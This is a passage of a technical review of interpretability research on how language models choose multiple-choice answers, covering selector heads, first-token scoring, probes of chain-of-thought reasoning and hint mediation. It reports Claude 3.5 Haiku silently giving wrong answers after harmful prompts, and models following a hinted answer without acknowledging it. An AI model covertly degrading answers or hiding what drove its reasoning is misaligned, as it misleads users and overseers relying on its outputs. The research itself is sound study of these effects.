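In Llama 2 7B, much of the gap comes from a bias toward one letter. On MMLU, the model answered correctly 73.4 percent of the time when A was right and 0.6 percent of the time when C was right. The heads are also biased, but less severely. The most reliable one, head 24 in layer 14, picked the right option 58.5 percent of the time when it was B and 14.4 percent when it was D.

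The best evidence about the cause comes from a test that requires no knowledge. Llama 2 7B had to choose which option corresponds to a word such as "optimal", where the options were that word and three random ones. The letters it emitted were often wrong, but its best attention heads almost always identified the right option, with accuracy nearly 60 points higher. Similar questions about word fragments, given to Chinchilla, could not show whether the model failed to find the option or failed to link it to its letter. In Llama 2 7B a head finds the option, so the failure comes later, either in linking the option to its letter (symbol binding) or in a preference for a particular letter.

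The heads also contribute to the model's answer. When the researchers set the outputs of the ten best heads to zero, accuracy fell on most datasets, sometimes below chance. A fall below chance suggests that zeroing the heads also did other damage.

### The end of an option and its letter

Tulchinskii and colleagues compared several tokens as representatives of an option: the letter, the full stop after the letter, the full stop after the option text, and the line break. Without solved examples, the last two worked best in Llama 2 7B and the letter was almost useless, mostly because the causal mask prevents the letter from attending to the option text that follows it. Wong and colleagues used probes and found their mark of correctness at the same line breaks.

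With five examples in the prompt, the letter became more useful, though in different heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that several types of selecting head exist. A head can still find the right letter by its position in the list, as Chinchilla's correct letter heads do, and solved examples may enable this step in Llama 2 7B. If so, the letter scores low without examples because the model has not linked its choice to the letter.

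### Does an accurate head show what the model knows?

The researchers needed the right answers to find the head, but its accuracy on unseen questions must come from the model's own computation. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so picking one takes at most 10 bits of information from the labels, far too little to encode the answers to thousands of new questions. A linear probe, by comparison, fits thousands of weights to the labels.

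Researchers can use the known correct answers to decide which head to trust when heads disagree, but the model can't. One MMLU question asks which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*. Head 24 in layer 14 picks Madonna, the correct answer, while head 20 in the same layer, also one of the best heads, picks Whitney Houston. The model contains both a correct answer and a wrong one, and calling the correct one the model's knowledge depends on already knowing who was in the film.

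Using labeled questions to choose a head may also select a particular criterion for the best answer. Llama 3 70B scores 75 to 82 percent by letter on three of the tests, so it can link options to letters. On HaluDialogue it scores only 44.3 percent by letter, while the chosen head reaches 67.8. Poor symbol binding can't easily explain a gap that appears on only one test. The "most suitable" reply is open to interpretation, and the labeled questions may have picked out a head whose choices happen to match those of the dataset's authors. In Llama 2 7B, two heads that work well on most tests do about as well as the specially chosen ones except on HaluDialogue, which fits this explanation.

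Tulchinskii and colleagues also propose a way to find heads without labels. They score each head by multiplying its attention to the ends of the options by the share of questions on which its most-attended option differs from its usual one. Four of the best heads in Llama 2 7B rank among the top 20 by this score. The score identifies heads that respond to the options, but it can't show which of the 20 picks the right answer to the Madonna question.

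A head's score is also not the upper limit of what the model can do. With five solved examples, Llama 2 7B reached 43.8 percent on MMLU by letter, compared with 33.6 percent for its best head without examples. Five examples can't teach it the facts for thousands of questions on other subjects, so it must have had more knowledge than either measure showed without examples. In a separate comparison with four options and no examples, scoring the wording of each option gave 38 percent on MMLU and 52 percent on HellaSwag, compared with 35 and 38 percent for the QK-score. Scoring the wording is also simpler and needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals.

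Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Training Llama 2 7B on HaluDialogue raised its accuracy by letter from 21.1 to 92.3 percent and the best head's accuracy from about 37 to 90.5 percent. The best head's accuracy should have stayed about the same if training had only repaired the output, so training evidently changed how the model selects an option as well as how it reports one.

For a more recent model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the researchers counted how often the letter and the best head succeed on the same question:

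| Test | Letter wrong, head right | Letter right, head wrong | Share of letter errors the head gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.0% | 6.1% | 24% |
| CosmosQA | 8.6% | 2.6% | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 5.9% | 5.3% | 33% |
| HaluDialogue | 15.1% | 6.4% | 33% |

The MMLU figure is weak evidence that the model knew the answers to the questions it got wrong, because random guessing among the four original letters would also get about 25 percent of them right. On HellaSwag, the difference between the first two columns could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The evidence that the model had computed correct answers it didn't emit is strongest on CosmosQA, where the head corrects nearly half of the errors and makes few correct answers wrong.

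The paper suggests that models often choose well in the middle layers and then revise the choice for the worse. Its count of heads in the DeepSeek model supports this only in part. On questions that the model answers correctly, 22 of the 28 heads in a layer about four fifths of the way through choose the right option. On questions it gets wrong, no more than about half of the heads in the last third of the model choose the same option. Tulchinskii and colleagues call this a "failure to consolidate". The model has several candidate answers and never settles clearly on one, rather than computing the right answer and then overwriting it.

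Around the middle of the model, up to 25 of the 28 heads select option F, whether or not the final answer is right. The researchers interpret this as uncertainty because they describe F as "I don't know". In their prompt template, however, F reads "None of the above", so the heads may be selecting whichever option is listed last. Moving both extra options to the top of the list would distinguish these explanations.

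### Harmful intent in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Llama 2 7B, a selecting head often picks the right option, but the model still outputs the wrong letter. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the selecting heads themselves shift away from the right option. Purvi Goel and colleagues wrote 129 two-option questions, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with 100 percent accuracy. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. In an invented example, the user might announce a plan to puncture a neighbour's tires and then ask which is sharper, A. a spoon or B. a nail.

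Guessing between two options gives about 50 percent accuracy. If the model reliably withheld the right answer by choosing the other option, its accuracy would be close to zero. The average accuracy is compatible with near-random answers on every question or with consistent withholding on half of them. Repeating each question with the options swapped would help to distinguish these two explanations.

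The researchers checked whether the model still represented the right answer by measuring the "correct answer" feature that Kamath and colleagues had found at the tokens of right options. The harmful statement weakened this feature overall, but it remained stronger on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases. The feature is only a proxy for knowledge, but this result makes it unlikely that most of the errors came from missing knowledge.

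The researchers next considered whether the heads still select the right option and a later component, such as the last MLP, reverses the choice. In an ordinary question, the heads attend to the right option because the "correct answer" feature in the keys matches query features that signal a need for a multiple-choice answer. When the prompt contained a harmful statement, both options got similar attention, and the wrong one often got slightly more. This argues against a late reversal, because the change had already happened by the time these heads selected an option.

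The proposed cause is a second interaction within the same heads. Harmful phrases activate "harm detection" features, which contribute to the keys. At the last token, a "refuse-and-redirect" feature contributes to the query. In other text, this feature is active where the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. It matches the "harm detection" features badly, which lowers the attention score. In one typical head, their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs of features, while the interaction between "refuse-and-redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible.

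A simplified formula shows what this account requires. Let $c$ be the strength of the "correct answer" feature on an option, $h$ the strength of "harm detection" there, and $r$ the strength of "refuse-and-redirect" at the last token. With positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the right option's lead in attention score is roughly

$$s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}} = \alpha\,(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}}) - \beta r\,(h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{wrong}})$$

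If harm detection were equally strong on both options, the last term would be zero and the refusal feature couldn't change which option wins. So harm detection has to be stronger on the right option, which is plausible because the nail would puncture the tire and the spoon wouldn't.

### What the interventions support

The formula predicts that weakening $r$, weakening $h$ on the right option, and strengthening $h$ on the wrong one should each help. Goel and colleagues tried all three by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs.

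| Condition or intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no harmful statement | 100% |
| harmful statement, no intervention | 48.1% |
| weaken "refuse-and-redirect" | 93% |
| weaken it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
| weaken "harm detection" on the right option | no consistent recovery |
| strengthen "harm detection" on the wrong option | 81% |

The query-only intervention is the most informative because it leaves the feature in place for everything else the model computes. The recovery must therefore come through the attention of these heads. General damage to the model would hardly raise accuracy from chance to 93 percent, so it can't explain the result.

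Weakening harm detection on the right option did not restore accuracy, which counts against the simple version of the account. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and many layers, so weakening one has little effect. They also found that "refuse-and-redirect" interacts with parts of the computation that their features don't capture. The harm side of the mechanism is therefore less certain than the refusal side, which has good causal support.

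The output letter follows the option that the heads attend to, which suggests that symbol binding still works. A feature associated with refusals changes which option is selected. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100 percent even with the harmful statements. Assistant training must therefore have created the mechanism or brought an existing one into use, and the researchers leave open which.

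Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If it holds up, it also limits the QK-score. The attention of these heads has shifted, so a score taken from them would favour the wrong option about as often as the letter does. To recover the right answer, a researcher would have to look at the options themselves, where the "correct answer" feature is still active.

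### The first letter and the written answer

An evaluator can also get an answer that the model never gives. Many tests look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply and take the highest, even if some other token, such as "Sure", is far more probable. In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this letter with the answer that the model then wrote. They used a trained classifier to determine which option the text chose. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, they found the following:

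| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Comparing accuracy misses most of the disagreement between the two answers. In Llama 2 7B, they differ on half of the questions, but their scores differ by only 6 points. On many of those questions, either both answers are wrong or only one is right, and the questions that only one answer gets right offset those that only the other gets right.

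Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, yet its letter probabilities still gave an answer to each. On survey questions about public issues, this model's disagreement rate reached 66.2 percent, again partly because of refusals. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the output changed for reasons unrelated to knowledge, but a reader can see that Llama refused, while Claude's wrong letter looks like an ordinary mistake.

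The rest of the mismatch has more to do with form. One version of the survey prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". With this prompt, the first-letter method gave C about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1 percent when the prompt instructed the model to begin with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. The example strongly affected the letter's probability but had much less effect on the option the model went on to choose.

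*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, identifies a simple technical cause. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually starts with "Answer:", so the letter comes second or third. Gemma scored 30.2 percent when graded on the letter read at the first position and 50.8 percent when graded on its written answer. Reading the letter at the later position helped slightly, but the written answers remained more consistent when the researchers reordered the options. Part of the gap comes from measuring at a position where the model isn't about to output a letter, so a wrong result there is weak evidence of a failure in knowledge or symbol binding.

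### What newer models do

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested somewhat newer models. They measured how often the most probable first token is an option letter at all. They then started the reply for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured again. These are the results on MMLU:

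| Model | Top token is a letter | Accuracy when ranking only the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without the opening, Llama 3.1 8B would begin with a letter on fewer than one question in ten, but the letter it ranks highest is still correct 63.1 percent of the time. These models can evidently rank the letters well even when their most likely first token is something else, so a first token that isn't a letter doesn't mean that the choice is missing. Gemma 2 9B is an exception. Its accuracy rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent with the opening, and to 70.2 percent when the prompt asked for only a letter.

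With the opening, Llama's top token was a letter 99.3 percent of the time, so counting all tokens instead of only the letters should lower accuracy by at most 0.7 points. But Cappelletti and colleagues report 64.0 percent, 4.4 points lower than when only the letters are counted. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which forms of a letter counted as answers.

The first token can also be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. In "A possible answer could be C", it is the article "A". Starting the reply with "my answer is:" makes this less likely, because the next token is then normally the answer. Many of the interpretability experiments avoid the same problem by ending the prompt with "Answer:" or an opening bracket, which is one reason their results may not carry over to a model that replies in full sentences.

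For many commercial models, outsiders can't compare the letter a model writes with the letter it gives the highest probability. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, notes that GPT-4o reveals the probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens, but that Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini don't. When a model always outputs its most probable token, the two letters match only if that token is a letter. It often wasn't in the models that Cappelletti and colleagues tested, but *MORABLES* states that the two match without mentioning this condition.

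The probability of the first token may have become an even poorer guide in some recent models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions to mathematics problems with less likely tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 0.0000003, but its solutions were correct almost equally often with either. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70 to 55 percent between the same two ranks. The tuned model's high probability reflected how to begin a reply. On a lettered question, the first token can be the answer itself, so this result applies only when the reply opens with something else.

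## The answer letter after written reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, before they give an answer letter. Every token they write joins the text that later tokens can attend to. When the model finally answers, it can therefore copy a letter from the prompt or from its own reasoning. Suppose it responds to the planet question like this:

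```
Mercury is closest to the Sun, so B seems likely. But Venus has
a thick atmosphere that traps heat. The answer must be A.
Final answer: A
```

The A in "The answer must be A" comes after all the options and most of the argument, unlike the A in the prompt, so the model can store its verdict on Venus at that position. An attention head that copies this A doesn't have to link an option to its letter, because the model did that when it wrote the sentence. Blocking attention from the last token to the prompt's letters might then have no effect, even though the model used those letters earlier.

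The final letter may therefore reveal little about when the model chose its answer. Researchers have looked for that choice in the model's internal states as it writes its reasoning.

### Answers that are readable early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, report that large models often have an answer long before their reasoning reveals it. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the letter that the model would finally give, right or wrong. They used three methods:

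- A probe reads the model's internal states up to the cut.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut, starts the answer for the model and takes the most probable letter.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text up to the cut and may reply that it can't tell.

A linear probe on single positions reached only 32 percent accuracy for R1 on MMLU-Redux. An attention probe, which learns to weight and combine all the positions so far, averaged 88 percent over the whole chain. So a probe can rarely read the answer from the current token's state alone, but it usually can from all the states up to that token.

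On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved in accuracy. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the internal states do. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

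Forced answering involves no training and the model itself supplies the letter, so this result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the probe. The model could evidently have answered many easy questions immediately.

An early answer can still change during the reasoning. On a question about the output of a Python 3 command, R1's probe had reached 90 percent confidence in option B, which fits Python 2. When the reasoning reached the difference between the two versions, both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

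### The letter that comes next

A probe can correctly predict the final letter without detecting a choice. Just before the model writes "B seems likely", its state must contain the information needed to produce B. If B is also the final answer, the probe can succeed by detecting only the letter the model is about to write.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) train two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next option the model will mention and the other to predict its final answer. To separate the two, they test both probes where the next option mentioned differs from the final answer, as it does just before "B" in the example.

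They followed the method of Boppana and colleagues with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which finished its answer within 4,096 tokens on 670 of 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions. These are the results:

| Where the probes look | Next option | Final letter |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the way through | | 29.4% |
| end of the reasoning | | 91.5% |
| just before the first mention of a different option | 79.4% | 30.3% |

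Always guessing the most common letter would correctly predict the final letter 26.7 percent of the time, so the result at the quarter mark could be chance. The last row covers 432 cases in which the model had not yet mentioned the option it finally chose.

However, one control failed. When the researchers shuffled the next-option labels before training, the probe should have scored about 33 percent but scored 42.6. Models tend to discuss the options in order, which makes the next one partly predictable without information from the current state. The real probe still scored far higher, at 79.4 percent, but Han and colleagues followed the rules they had set in advance and don't count this test as evidence for their claim.

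The 79.4 percent also comes from a probe trained to find the next option. It shows that the next option is readable at that point, but not that a probe trained on final answers would mistake the next option for the final answer. To test for that mistake, the researchers would have to count how often the final-answer probe outputs the next option.

The low score at the quarter mark does not refute the earlier claim either. The probe could use only the last 64 tokens, while the probe in *Reasoning Theater* could use everything, including the option texts in the prompt. Boppana and colleagues also tested this 7-billion-parameter model. Their probe averaged 64 percent over the whole chain, and its accuracy stayed flat until late in the reasoning. With an average that high, it was almost certainly above chance for much of the chain. The shorter window is therefore a likely reason for the different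 results.

### Where the final answer isn't readable yet

The better evidence in Han and colleagues' paper comes from DecisionDepth, an artificial task in which the model applies rules to choose among named candidates. The candidates appear in random places and have no letters. The researchers compare how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

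Here $M$ is the next candidate the model mentions, $F$ is its final answer, and $K$ is the number of candidates. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate in 96.6 percent of cases (chance was 23.4 percent) and the final answer in 22.1 percent (chance was 18.6 percent). Chance is higher for $M$ because the test uses only positions where the next candidate is a wrong one. After subtracting chance from each result, the gap is about 0.70, compared with 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

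The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe identified it 18 percent of the time, which is chance level. It was right 39 percent of the time four tokens before and 86 percent of the time one token before.

To check whether the probe was too weak, the researchers inserted an artificial signal for the final answer into the states. The probe detected this signal even at a tenth of full strength. But it might still miss the model's answer if the model stores it in a form unlike the artificial signal.

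In an exploratory test, they also copied the state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name in 70 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when the copied state came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when no state was copied. The state before a name necessarily controls which name comes next, but it apparently has little influence on the conclusion. The swap leaves the earlier positions intact, however, so it can't show whether they already held a decision.

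The task may explain why the final answer wasn't readable. Qwen needs to work through the rules, and at the end of the prompt the probe did no better than chance at identifying its final answer. Qwen may not have chosen an answer yet at the positions in the main test. In this respect, DecisionDepth is more like the GPQA-Diamond questions than the easy ones in MMLU-Redux.

### A final letter readable before any letter is written

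Han and colleagues also report a contrary result. They gave Qwen3-8B ordinary MMLU questions, let it reason before answering, and used probes with access to all the text so far. At positions where the next option and the final answer differed, the next-option probe beat its baseline by 23 points, and the final-answer probe beat its own baseline by 63.

The probe could already predict the model's final answer at 40 points above the baseline from positions before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, so it can't have been copying a letter from there. It also predicted the model's choice rather than the right answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's letter 80 percent of the time and the right letter 12 percent.

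The final answer is easier for a probe to predict because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next option keeps changing. The 40-point gap between the two probes therefore doesn't measure how much more information the states contain about one than the other.

The researchers tried to find out why the order reversed, but their next-option probes for DecisionDepth failed to train properly under the new method. In a run on MMLU that they call exploratory, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was clearly more readable than the next option at one of two layers, the opposite of its result on DecisionDepth. So the reversal probably doesn't require a different model. The task, the positions and the type of probe also changed, and any of them could be responsible.

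### Stopping after each sentence

A researcher can also look for the point at which further reasoning stops changing the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from tests of mathematics and logic. With $p_i$ for the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, they define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

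$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

As with the hard decision layer, the definition always selects a sentence, but here the size of the rise is better evidence of a sudden change. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second-largest. Depending on the test, Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

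These figures exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That would remove most easy recall questions, on which R1 had its answer from the start. For the remaining questions, the reasoning before the boundary matters. Models often became confident in an answer and later changed it, so a confident forced answer doesn't by itself show that the boundary has passed.

Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after the boundary as having little or no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems:

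| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion. The model could still attend to the intact earlier part when they changed the later part, but they removed the later part when they changed the earlier one, which left the model no intact reasoning to use. The answer also changed in 28 percent of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong, which is hard to explain if the later part no longer has any influence.

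The researchers also acknowledge that the words they add to force an answer push the model to settle on one. A forced letter therefore shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning there, but not whether it would otherwise have stopped considering alternatives.

### How a hint reaches the answer

If the prompt contains a hint, it can affect the final letter directly or by changing the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure the two routes separately with causal mediation analysis. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the same question with a hint, $c$ the reasoning written without the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. The probability of the hinted letter is $p_h$. Averaged over questions, the effects are

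$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The direct effect adds the hint and keeps the original reasoning. The indirect effect removes the hint from the prompt but inserts the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. For the planet question, suppose the hint is that a professor thinks the answer is B. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of B |
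|---|---|---|
| no hint | written without the hint | 0.10 |
| hint | written without the hint | 0.30 |
| no hint | written with the hint | 0.50 |

The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

The researchers applied this to reasoning that never mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect on the hinted letter was significantly above zero in all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger on two of the datasets in Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two in Llama 3 8B. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen3 32B, the reasoning written with the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted letter.

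A simpler test also indicates that both routes matter. On 1,181 ARC-Easy questions, Gemma switched to the professor's answer and, according to another model that judged the texts, did not acknowledge the hint. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer on 531 of these questions. On the other 650, the hinted prompt was enough to produce the same letter.

Part of the indirect effect could come from copying. In the examples Zaman and Srivastava give, the reasoning usually ends by naming the answer, as in "the correct answer is (B) closed". If that sentence is part of $c_h$, the model can copy the hinted answer from it, and the argument before it may not matter. Deleting the sentence and measuring the indirect effect again would show how much the argument contributes.

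The hint also lowers the total probability of the other options. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can work by suppressing alternatives as well as by supporting the hinted option. But as in the knockouts of wrong letters, their probability may fall only because the hinted letter's logit rises. Only the separate logits could distinguish suppression from this effect.

### An early choice without letters

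*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) offers preliminary evidence that a model can lean towards an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and longer reasoning hardly helped.

Jo read the model's states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked whether the model was going to choose walking or driving, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses at a point just before the recommendation, but for only 4 of 23 states from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for most of the samples that didn't contain that word, so it wasn't just repeating the text.

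The unrelated prompts were about subjects such as philosophy and recipes, so they don't rule out that the oracle answers "walk" for any discussion of a short trip. The readout also didn't distinguish responses that went on to recommend walking from those that recommended driving. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 walking responses and 5 of the 6 driving responses. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. If so, the early state is a leaning that further reasoning can still change.

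The oracle's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. At positions that included the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both choices, but in only 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended. The options have no letters, so the study covers only the choice of an option and can't show when a model later links that option to its letter.

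### What each kind of evidence adds

Tests grade the final letter, which shows the option the model gave but not why it gave it. A model might answer B because it got a fact about the planets wrong or because a professor suggested B, and the letter would be the same.

A written explanation shows which options the model discussed and where it changed course, and these changes carry some information about its internal state. In R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues found 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and corrections per step when the probe was confident throughout, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. Omissions are harder to interpret. When given the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B often failed to acknowledge it in a single response, but the chance that at least one of 16 responses would acknowledge it was close to 90 percent. Generating more responses made little difference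 for hints in the metadata.

An internal readout can reveal an answer before the text does, or a leaning that never appears in the text. To count as evidence of a choice, it should predict the final answer even where the model is about to write a different one. Changing the state should also change the final answer, because a readable signal may have no effect on it, as the patches after the last option showed. Jo cites one study that reports such an effect, in which Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning began. Shifting the state in the direction the probe had found reversed the answer in more than half of cases.
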